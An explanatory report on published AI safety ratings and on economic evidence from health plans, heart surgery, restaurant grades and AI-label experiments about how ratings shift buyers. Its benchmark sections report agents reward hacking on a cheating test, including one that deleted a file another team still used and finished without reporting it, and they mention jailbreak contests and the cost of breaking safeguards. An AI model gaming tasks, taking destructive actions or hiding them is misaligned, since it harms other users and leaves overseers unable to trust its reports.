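# How published AI safety ratings change who uses which models, and where the risk goes

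## What AI safety ratings measure and what sorting means

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or label that compares AI companies, models or products on safety. These ratings are new. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, first came out in November 2024 and is now in its fourth edition, and two public test suites for single models followed as late as 1 December 2026. The organisations that produce ratings, or raters, hope that people will move to safer systems, that companies will make their systems safer, or both. People switching models may not reduce total harm, because someone who leaves an unsafe model does nothing to protect the people still using it. Economists have studied this problem for decades in markets where ratings are older, such as those for hospitals, bonds and cars. There is still very little evidence about how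 anyone uses the many AI safety ratings now available.

Several parties stand between a model and the person it might harm. For example, a school might buy a tutoring app from a small company, which pays a larger company for access to the language model that writes the tutor's answers. The larger company is the provider, because it builds a model and releases it or sells access to it. The small company is the deployer, because it puts a provider's model into a product that others use. The pupils are the users. They chose neither the app nor the model, and quite possibly nobody at the school knows which model the app runs on.

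Any of these people could learn of a bad rating for that model, but only the app company can swap the model. The school can change apps if it can find out which models the alternatives use, and a pupil can do little except stop using the tutor. The provider and the app company can both contribute to the safety of the finished product. The provider supplies safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse or avoid harmful actions, and the app company may add its own instructions and filters.

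### Grades for companies

Some raters grade the provider as an organisation, looking at what it has promised, what it discloses, and who inside it can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, does this twice a year. For its Summer 2026 edition, it assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a company questionnaire, with evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing and nine concern current harms. The rest cover risk assessment, safety frameworks (a company's written policy for handling catastrophic risks), governance, and "existential safety" (keeping control of much more capable systems).

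Seven reviewers (six academics and the head of a youth advocacy group) then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in Winter 2025 | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
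| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not included | F |

The best grade is a C+, and three companies fail. The letter grades don't show how unevenly the scores are spaced. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the American grade-point scale, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points and got a C. Google DeepMind also got a C, though it scored more than 0.25 points below OpenAI. The overall ranking can also mislead readers who are concerned about one kind of harm. Meta scored well above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but the panel marked it below both on current harms, presumably the domain a school would care about most.

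In its summary, the Future of Life Institute describes the index's purpose as making safety practices visible and comparable to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards." Helping customers choose models was not the main purpose.

### Test scores for models

Other raters test the model rather than the company. The most extensive recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security firm. It holds reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks across nine risk areas, from chemical and biological weapons to bias. Gray Swan has run its chemical and biological misuse tests on 54 models, but its test of cheating by agents (models that carry out a task over many steps on their own) on only 20. It keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. It also runs public contests in which people use prompts to get past models' safeguards. In the November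 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant.

The Reward Hacking test shows how widely models can differ. Reward hacking means using a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the job properly. Gray Swan gives each agent 25 scenarios built around ordinary work and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

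OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the smaller gaps could be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so buyers should give little weight to a difference of a point or two near the top of the list. A model can also rank differently on another test. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

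Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another model-level rating in the same week. The benchmarking company's index combines five evaluations of how models handle harmful and harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests alone, so the index also gives credit for answering harmless ones, though refusing harmful ones counts for more. The company restricted this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, leaving out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. The index's stated aim is to help users and decision-makers pick a suitable model, which makes it much closer to a shopping guide than the Future of Life Institute's report card.

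Safety ratings depend heavily on test conditions. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through the provider's own service. It ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, on local machines without any added safety filters. This is a sensible way to imitate a motivated attacker, but it also means that a tutoring company that runs an open-weight model behind good filters has a safer product than the model's score suggests. Scores can also become outdated quickly. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that providers keep adjusting their safeguards.

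Safeguards can also be rated in money rather than percentages. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from a model with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI put four models through the same test. Less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks.

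### Product ratings and certificates

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* are for parents and teachers, who mostly deal with products and are unlikely to read a jailbreak benchmark. Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit long known for its age ratings of films and games, and it compares its AI reviews to nutrition labels. Its reviewers judge each product against eight principles, including fairness, responsible use of data, and the safety of children and teenagers. They have reviewed general chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, companion apps such as Character.AI, the tutor Khanmigo, and AI assistants for teachers. They review Google's Gemini twice, as the version for children under 13 and as the version with protections for teenagers. A rater that scored only the underlying model could not distinguish between the two. In January 2026, Common Sense Media announced that xAI's chatbot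 Grok was not safe for teenagers.

For a certificate, an auditor checks an organisation against a written standard and either issues the certificate or does not, so a buyer gets no ranking. The relevant standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades models' resistance to attack in five bands and presents the results as records that can support an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But the audit concerns how a company manages its systems, so a company could pass it while selling a model with mediocre safeguards.

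### Where raters disagree

With so many ratings, some disagreement is inevitable, most clearly over Meta and Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%; the median was 18%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

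One percentage point means little on a scale where the researchers often had to choose between 25% and 50% for a single criterion. Stelling and colleagues' scores are best read as rating the two frameworks about equal, whereas AI Lab Watch scored one company four times as high as the other. They attribute the difference to the narrower scope of their scoring. They read only the frameworks, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may". Meta's framework describes how particular threats might unfold and makes fuller commitments to monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary phrases. The other raters also counted evidence such as published safety research and the reports that accompany new models.

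The Summer 2026 index gives this explanation some support. Its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+ overall, but their grades for safety frameworks were only a notch apart, at C and C-. The disagreement is also small. Only five companies appear in both the SaferAI study and the index, and both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. They differ only on which company comes third.

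Even a perfectly consistent score for a framework would measure only what the company wrote, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. A company might also earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything.

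Model tests avoid this weakness because they measure behaviour, but raters have not settled on a common method for them either. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments.

### From a company's grade to a classroom

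If the school finds out that its tutor runs on a Google model and looks up Google DeepMind's grade, a C, it learns something about the company's habits but fairly little about the tutor. The spread among one company's models can be larger than the spread among companies. On Gray Swan's Reward Hacking test, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Flash's rate is worse than the 50.9% that Faisal gives for Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, which has an F. In FAR.AI's results, a Google model and an xAI model both took little to break, although the companies' grades are two letters apart.

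A score for the model itself would help more, if the test were relevant to the job. A tutor that only converses has few chances to delete another team's files, so its rate of reward hacking matters less than how it responds to a distressed fourteen-year-old. Judging that may require a rating of the use rather than the model. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) is one of the few such ratings. Its reviewers tested several leading chatbots on conversations about mental health with teenagers and rated the whole use "Unacceptable", although the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. One of them was Claude, whose maker holds the highest company grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health*, written for Californian school boards, explains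 that the label means harm is too likely and its consequences are too serious.

Company grades are still useful. Anyone who wants to know whether a provider will test its next model properly, or admit it when something goes wrong, has to look at the company. But a school that reads a provider's C+ as a rating of the tutoring app it uses has misread the grade.

### Sorting and product change

Ratings can alter the amount of harm through sorting or product change. Sorting is a change in which users use which suppliers' models, while the models stay the same. Product change occurs when a supplier responds to ratings by changing how safe a model is.

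In a hypothetical country, two models, A and B, power all the tutoring apps, and a hundred schools use each. In a typical term, a school using A gets one harmful answer and a school using B gets ten, so the country has 1,100 harmful answers a term. A rater then publishes a comparison, and forty schools switch from B to A. Now 140 schools get one harmful answer each and sixty get ten, which brings the total down to 740. This drop is due to sorting, because schools switched models but neither provider changed its model. The forty schools that switched are much better off. The pupils at the sixty schools still using B, the remaining users, face the same risk as before.

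Suppose instead that no school switches models, but the comparison prompts model B's provider to retrain it until each school using it sees four harmful answers a term. The total falls to 500. This is product change, and it affects every school that uses model B, including those where nobody has heard of the rating.

The first calculation was based on all schools being alike, which they probably are not. Suppose the forty that moved teach older pupils who rarely ask anything risky. Each of those schools saw only four harmful answers a term on model B, while each of the other sixty saw fourteen, so the average was still ten. If model A cuts any school's number to a tenth, the move lowers the national total only to 956. The average for schools on model B rises from ten to fourteen, though the model hasn't changed. Anyone who judged model B by its record in schools would wrongly conclude that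 it had got worse.

Sorting also doesn't require users to choose a model. If the tutoring company replaces model B with model A in its app, every pupil switches models at once, most without knowing it.

In real data it can be hard to tell which of these has happened, or whether a rating contributed to it. Faisal reports a reward-hacking rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for the later Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's tracker cannot have caused what looks like a large improvement by the provider, because both models were already out when Gray Swan published it. Meta's rise from D to D+ between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index did follow a published grade, but it also came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The institute notes that Meta was one of five companies that published or updated fuller safety frameworks in that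 period.

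## How a published score changes a buyer's choice

In the example of the two tutoring models, forty of a hundred schools switched after a rater published a comparison. Real buyers may be much less likely to switch. A buyer here is whoever makes the choice, such as a parent picking a chatbot, a school picking an app, or a deployer picking a model. A score changes a buyer's choice only if the buyer sees it, understands it, finds that it differs from what they believed before, cares about the difference, and is able to switch.

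Dafny and Dranove (2005), in *Do Report Cards Tell Consumers Anything They Don't Already Know?*, describe much the same chain for American health plans. They note that enrolment data show only whether every step in it happened. If no buyers switch after a rater publishes a score, market shares don't show whether they missed the score, doubted it or had no way to act on it. Researchers have run some experiments with AI users, but the measurements below come from health insurance, heart surgery and restaurants, and applying them to AI requires some assumptions.

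### A model of the choice

Economists often describe such choices with a logit model, which turns the value of each option into a share of buyers. The value of option j to buyer i is

Vᵢⱼ = qⱼ − pⱼ + wᵢ × E(sⱼ | rⱼ)

where q is the option's quality apart from safety, p is its price, and w is the weight that this buyer puts on safety. The last term, E(s | r), is how safe the buyer expects the option to be, given its rating. Buyers also have private reasons for preferring one option, such as a familiar interface, and the model treats these as random. With two options, A and B, and a standard assumption about how private tastes vary, the shares follow from

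share of A = exp(V of A) / (exp(V of A) + exp(V of B))

The unit of value depends on how much buyers' private tastes vary. One unit is a little over half the standard deviation of buyers' preference for one option over the other.

Suppose two tutoring apps are equally good, cost the same and seem equally safe. They split the market 50-50. A rater then publishes a score that makes app A worth 0.4 units more to everyone. Since exp(0.4) is about 1.49, A's share becomes 1.49 / 2.49, or about 60%. About ten buyers in every hundred switch to A, all of whom had preferred B by less than 0.4 units.

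If only half of the buyers see the score, they split 60-40 and the rest stay at 50-50, so the market ends up at about 55-45. A score worth only 0.2 would produce the same split if everyone saw it. It is therefore impossible to tell from the shares alone whether few buyers saw a persuasive score or many saw a weak one.

Now suppose that everyone sees the score, but schools on app B would have to retrain staff and move pupils' records to switch, a burden equal to 0.4 units. Every school on B preferred it at least slightly before seeing the score. The burden of switching cancels the 0.4 that the score adds to the case for A, so none of them has a reason to move. New schools have nothing to switch from, so they still split 60-40. A rating can therefore shift a market gradually through new customers while every existing user of the lower-rated app keeps using it.

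A buyer can also understand a safety score perfectly and still give it almost no weight. A school choosing an AI tutor bears almost none of the risk of a biological attack, one of the dangers behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. Surgical patients and diners bear the risks measured by the ratings they use, so evidence about them probably overstates how much buyers would respond to AI ratings of harm to other people.

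### When buyers already know

A score's effect on expected safety depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, a study of online ratings, use the standard Bayesian rule for this. Applied to safety, it is

expected safety = k × average score + (1 − k) × earlier belief, with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is how uncertain the buyer was before seeing the scores, σ² is how noisy a single score is, and n is the number of scores. Buyers will mostly follow the scores if they were uncertain and have many reliable ones, but will barely change their minds if they already felt sure.

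Say that buyers expect both apps to be a 5 out of 10 for safety, and a rater gives A a 7 and B a 5. If buyers weigh the score and their earlier belief equally, they now expect a 6 from A. With a safety weight of 0.4 per point, that is the 0.4 units in the example above. But if buyers had expected a 7 and a 5 all along, the rating would leave their expectations where they were. A would have had 69% of the market before the rating and would have 69% after it. An observer who arrived later would find the top-rated app with more than twice as many customers as its rival and might well credit the rater. (A cautious buyer might value the added certainty, which this simple model leaves out.)

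Dafny and Dranove designed their study around this problem. Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, lets members choose between traditional coverage and private plans, which usually cost them less but restrict their choice of doctor. In November 1999 and again in November 2000, the government mailed about 40 million members a handbook with scores for the private plans. Members had to make some effort to see the scores, which were on pages 28 to 35 of 73 in the second handbook's Illinois edition, and the scores used data that were two or three years old. Switching plans was easier, at least formally, because members could do so at the end of any month and more than half of those in private plans paid no premium.

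The researchers followed each plan's enrolment by county from 1994 to 2002 and checked whether the trend changed after the scores came out. Members had already been moving towards better plans for years before the government mailed out the scores, and that trend was strong. Dafny and Dranove call this process market-based learning. It was almost twice as strong where *U.S. News & World Report* had rated affiliates of all the local plans, and word of mouth and past experience seemed to matter too.

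In a simulated county with one strong and one weak private plan, this learning alone doubled the strong plan's market share between 1994 and 2002. The government's report cards added an effect only 17% to 30% as large, partly because the weak plan had few members left to lose. Most of the strong plan's extra members came from traditional Medicare, and only about a third from the weak plan. In real markets with several private plans, most of the movement was between those plans. Still, the simulation is a reason to read AI market data carefully, because a highly rated chatbot could grow mainly by attracting people who had never used a chatbot, while the remaining users of a badly rated one stayed with it.

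Of the published scores that Dafny and Dranove tested, only the share of members who rated their own care 10 out of 10 had a clear effect on enrolment. Enrolment did not respond detectably to the score for how well doctors communicated, or to the share of women aged 50 to 69 who had recently had a mammogram. It also did not shift in line with three other quality measures when the scores were published. The government had audited those measures but left them out of the handbook. This makes it more likely that publication caused the response to the satisfaction score, because a general move towards good plans would also have shown up in the unpublished measures.

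The lack of response to mammography rates is a concern for AI raters because a safety benchmark is more like a screening rate than a satisfaction score. Dafny and Dranove found that the two scores were uncorrelated across plans, and attributed the satisfaction score's effect to how easily members could get a referral to a specialist. Members may not have cared about screening, or the published rates may have told some of them nothing new. In the main version of the analysis, enrolment was already shifting towards plans with high mammography rates before the scores came out. The data don't settle which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for a rater.

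Dafny and Dranove estimate that the report cards produced net switching of 3.1% of Medicare members nationwide, at a time when private plans covered 12% of them. They compare this with a study of retired federal employees and their survivors, in which ratings led 0.7% to switch and a similar share, 12.5%, were in such plans. They attribute part of the gap to delivery, because Medicare mailed its scores to everyone, whereas the retirees had to find theirs, for instance by buying the magazine that published them.

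Restaurant data also suggest that visibility matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added a prominent alert for the same low-scoring restaurants, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert used the same cut-off for a low score, so it probably worked mainly by making low scores easier to notice.

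### Patients and surgical report cards

A hospital's death rate ought to matter to patients more than almost any other score. New York State has collected data on every heart bypass operation performed there since the late 1980s. Its reports flag hospitals whose death rates are significantly above or below the state average after risk adjustment, a correction for how ill the patients were on arrival. As with the health plans, the scores were old when they came out. The state released its 1999 results in September 2002.

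Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, used data from 1991 to 1999 to compare each hospital's monthly number of bypass operations before and after its first flag, adjusting for statewide changes from year to year. In the twelve months after a high-mortality flag, a hospital did about 4.9 fewer operations a month, or roughly 10% of the average hospital's 50 or so. The standard error is 2.4, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger, and after the first year it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

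Hospitals with a low-mortality flag showed no clear gain in operations. The estimate for the first year was three extra a month with a standard error of 6.6, so the study could easily have missed a substantial increase. An earlier study by Mukamel and Mushlin, which Cutler and colleagues cite, found that market share grew faster for hospitals and surgeons with better reported results. Gains are also harder to detect than losses if patients who leave one hospital spread across many others. If five patients a month left one of the roughly 32 hospitals in the data and spread evenly over the rest, each of the others would gain about one patient every six months.

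The decline was entirely among patients with a below-average predicted risk of death. In the first year, flagged hospitals lost about 15% of these patients and none of their high-risk patients. At a hospital with an average mix of patients, that would raise the high-risk share from about 26% to 29%. Similarly, the schools that stayed on model B had riskier pupils on average after the others left.

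Healthier patients may have shopped around while sicker ones, who often need surgery quickly, had no time to. Cutler and colleagues lean towards a choice by patients or their cardiologists, but they also give reasons for doubt. Other researchers had found that cardiologists and insurers made little use of such reports. Surgeons at a flagged hospital might also have operated less or left, and if those who left did mostly routine cases, the data would show the same pattern. (The concern that surgeons avoid very sick patients to protect their scores is a separate one, about suppliers rather than buyers.) Data from New York alone also can't show whether the missing patients had surgery at a safer hospital or had none. The flag would have caused sorting if they went to a safer hospital, but if they had no surgery, its effect on their health would depend on whether they needed the operation.

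### Restaurant grades and the dispute over illness

Los Angeles restaurants are the best-known example of a score that changed demand. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded by introducing grade cards for restaurant windows from 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but restaurants had not displayed the results to customers. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, and any restaurant below 70 got a card with its actual score. Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the cards.

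Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched restaurants' hygiene inspection results to their quarterly sales-tax records for 1996 to 1998. Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display the cards, an A raised revenue by 5.7% (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant), a B raised it by about 0.7%, and a C lowered it by about 1%. The comparison group was restaurants that had not yet received a card, so some of the A restaurants' gain may have come from customers who switched from those restaurants.

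The contrast with health plans fits the model. Medicare members had sources other than the government's scores, and many had already acted on those sources. Diners could not see into the kitchen, so the card gave them new information.

The cards worked less well where display was optional. In those cities, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and the differences between grades were too small to distinguish from chance. Jin and Leslie suspect that many residents didn't realise display was optional in some cities, so a restaurant could have kept a poor grade out of its window without worrying anyone. A buyer has to know how to interpret a missing score as well as a published one. Most models on Gray Swan's tracker have no score for cheating by agents, and a blank there could mean many things. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, observe that little is known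 about what people learn from such ratings even when they see them.

Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, which became their study's most influential finding. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates it identified. Ho and colleagues reproduced the result from the same data source. They then extended the hospital records from five years to 26, added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness, and concluded that something other than the cards had caused the decline.

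In the mid-1990s, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which investigators linked mainly to contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grade cards, and they fell just as sharply in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
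|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which escaped the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same statistical model to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, they found an "effect" of about the same size. They also found that the model wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend. Admissions for foodborne illness were falling there, while those for other digestive disorders were rising. After they corrected this and used the southern counties as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero.

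In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over into neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline had begun years before the first grade card. Inspectors also needed months to visit the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect appeared at full strength across the region in the first quarter of 1998.

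The outbreak is a much better explanation. A later paper by Simon, Leslie and colleagues put the reduction at 13.1%, but Ho and colleagues found the same problems in it. However, Ho and colleagues have not shown that grading does nothing for health. Their corrected estimate is zero, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. In an earlier version of the reanalysis, they acknowledged that the better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

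Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures, so the evidence that diners responded to the cards still stands. The published scores in Los Angeles clearly changed customers' choices, but more than twenty years later nobody has reliably shown that fewer people fell ill.

### How strong the effects are

The choice model allows a rough comparison of these results. For an option with a small market share, losing 10% of its customers corresponds to losing about 0.1 units of value, which is roughly the effect of a high-mortality flag in New York. The gap between an A and a B in Los Angeles is about 0.05. Between two equal options, a score worth 0.1 would move the split from 50-50 to about 52-48, so the 60-40 split in the worked example assumes a larger effect than these results suggest. These effects are averages over all customers, including those who never noticed the score or could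 not act on it.

Ratings seem to have a much larger effect in experiments. Bohren and colleagues recruited people online to choose between two paid quizzes and a safe alternative, and most participants saw the average star ratings left by earlier players. They had little other information and no existing choice to abandon. Of those who took a quiz, 70.5% chose the one with the higher rating, which corresponds to almost 0.9 units. Some of them would have picked that quiz anyway, so 0.9 is an upper limit on the ratings' effect. Even so, the gap between 0.9 and 0.05 or 0.1 suggests that ratings can lose much of their effect when buyers are busy, already have opinions and would have to give something up to switch.

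In the same experiment, a single overall rating helped only when people wanted the same thing. When one quiz suited players under 30 and the other suited players over 50, ratings didn't change average earnings but shifted money towards the age group that early ratings favoured. Showing each group its own ratings raised earnings. An overall AI safety score could have a similar problem when buyers worry about different harms.

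Evidence from other markets is mixed. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) surveyed research on why sellers fail to disclose quality voluntarily and whether certifiers report it accurately. Nearly a decade later, Ho and colleagues wrote that report cards had only a "minimal" effect in leading patients to better nursing homes, and that school grades moved local house prices temporarily. They also cited a 2014 review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, which found little data to support disclosure policies and pointed to the Los Angeles restaurant study as a model of success.

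AI ratings differ from these examples in one way that should weaken their effect on users' choices and another that should strengthen it. Diners see a restaurant's card as they decide whether to go in, while most AI ratings are on the rater's own website. But experience teaches AI users less about safety than it taught Medicare members about their health plans. To tell GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate on Gray Swan's test (0.8%) from Claude Opus 5.5's (4.1%), a user would need several hundred runs of each and would have to catch the cheating every time. AI users are therefore more likely to learn something new from a published score than people whose friends have all tried the local health plans.

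## How AI users respond to scores, labels and news

In several experiments, people chose or used AI systems that carried a score or label. The labels covered accuracy, energy use, privacy, flattery and the quality of an investment adviser, but none was a safety rating like the Future of Life Institute's grades or Gray Swan's benchmark scores. Most participants were paid volunteers from online panels. Unlike the hospital and restaurant studies, these experiments are about AI, but applying their results to safety ratings still assumes that people would respond to a safety score in much the same way. Outside these experiments, the best evidence is a burst of switching from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026, which followed a news story.

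### Choosing with a score in view

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used a small artificial market to test whether people can avoid poor AI systems. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or a hotel review was fake. For each decision, a participant could answer alone or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

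Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy on a test. A low score always meant a poor system, but a third of the poor systems had high scores because they did well on the test and badly on new cases. A high score was therefore weaker evidence of a good system when more of the ten were poor. A safety benchmark can similarly overrate a model that refuses the harmful requests in the test but answers differently worded ones.

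| Poor systems out of ten | High-scoring systems that were good | Fall in the odds of picking a poor system when scores were visible | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 91% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 55% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Showing scores helped enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems from three to six. The benefit came almost entirely from sorting, meaning that people who saw the scores picked better systems. They did not hand over more decisions than people who saw only names.

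Participants without scores learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. Those with three poor systems in the pool overestimated how many there were, those with six or nine underestimated it, and their guesses barely improved. The task was harder than real life in one respect, because the pool changed after every round, so participants couldn't get to know a particular system. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months has a better chance of noticing at least its common faults.

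Erlei and colleagues also gave 30 people full information in the market with nine poor systems by adding a second score, for data quality. Together, the two scores identified the one good system with certainty. These participants rarely picked a poor system, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Earlier studies suggest that people get 50% to 60% of such questions right on their own, so nearly all the participants would have earned more by delegating everything. On average, they gave up nearly a fifth of what full delegation would have paid.

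Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI could each explain this, but the experiment did not test these explanations. The researchers also tested full information only in the worst market, so people might delegate more where good systems are common. Still, the result suggests that a rating can steer people who already use AI more easily than it can persuade reluctant people to use it.

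Energy labels had a much larger effect in a simpler choice. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 British participants two fictional chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. About half also saw energy grades, modelled on the European Union's A-to-G label for appliances, which gave the five-star chatbot an F and the three-star chatbot a B.

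The share of participants who picked the three-star chatbot rose about eightfold, from 4.7% without the energy grades to 39.3% with them. The odds of choosing it (the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't) rose almost thirteenfold, with a confidence interval from about six to 27. The label's effect was about 2.6 in the choice model's units, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 for restaurant grades and hospital flags.

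As with the paid quizzes, much of that gap probably comes from the artificial setting. The grade appeared right next to the chatbot's name, and the study used a single low-stakes task. Klesel and Messer expect a weaker effect in real use, and they caution against applying the result to medical, legal or financial decisions.

Still, the experiment is encouraging in one way for raters who measure harm to other people. Users gain almost nothing personally from a chatbot's lower energy use, yet more than a third of those who saw the grades accepted a lower performance rating to get it. The label had a larger effect on people who reported stronger environmental attitudes, but participants answered the questionnaire after choosing, so some may have described their attitudes to fit their choice.

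Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Yet among participants who saw the energy grades, those who chose the efficient chatbot reported lower satisfaction than those who chose the other (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and lower quality (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect: people had a worse experience because they expected one. That is plausible, but the expectation may have come from the three stars rather than the energy grade. Participants also chose their own chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in how harshly they rate chatbots.

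If users came to think of models with high safety ratings as less capable, the same effect could drive some users back to lower-rated models. No experiment described here tested this with a safety score.

### Privacy labels and certificates

A label that people would pay for gives suppliers a reason to earn it. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 610 people in a simulated online shop. Participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar), or share personal data so that an AI system could personalise the basket and raise its value to 35 coins. The data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would cost them 30 coins. A comparison group risked the same loss through a lottery instead of a leak.

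When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the AI system, whether they faced a leak or the lottery. Among those who knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% used the system when they faced the lottery, but only 42% did when a leak would expose their preferences and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income. The leak deterred people more than the lottery only when the risk was vague. A rater that gave users a precise figure for a vague risk might therefore bring some of them back to a product without making it any safer.

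Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk of a leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could avoid the risk by taking the standard basket, which was worth only 15 coins less. People who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had not used it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues had predicted that users would bid less, since they had already shown they would accept the risk. The researchers interpret the high bids as strong demand for labels.

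The bids are weaker evidence than they look. The ideal bid was 15 coins, the middle of the allowed range of 0 to 30, so people who had no idea what to bid may have ended up near it. Bids were also about as high in the lottery group, where no personal data was at risk, so they may reflect a dislike of losing money more than a wish for privacy.

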